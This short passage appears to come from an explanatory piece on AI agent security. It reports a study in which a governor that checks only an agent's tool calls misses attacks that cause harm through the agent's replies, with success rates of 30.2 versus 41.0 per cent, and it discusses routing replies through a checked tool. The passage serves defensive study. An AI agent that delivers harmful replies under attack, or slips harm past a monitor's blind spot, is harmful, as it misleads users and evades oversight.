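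The agent can also do harm through its replies. Sankar and colleagues' governor checks only tool calls, and attacks whose harm lies in the reply succeeded in 30.2 per cent of customer-service and travel runs with the governor, compared with 41.0 per cent without it. The email company can make "reply" a tool, which lets the governor check exactly who receives each reply, but deciding whether the advice in it is harmful still requires judgement.
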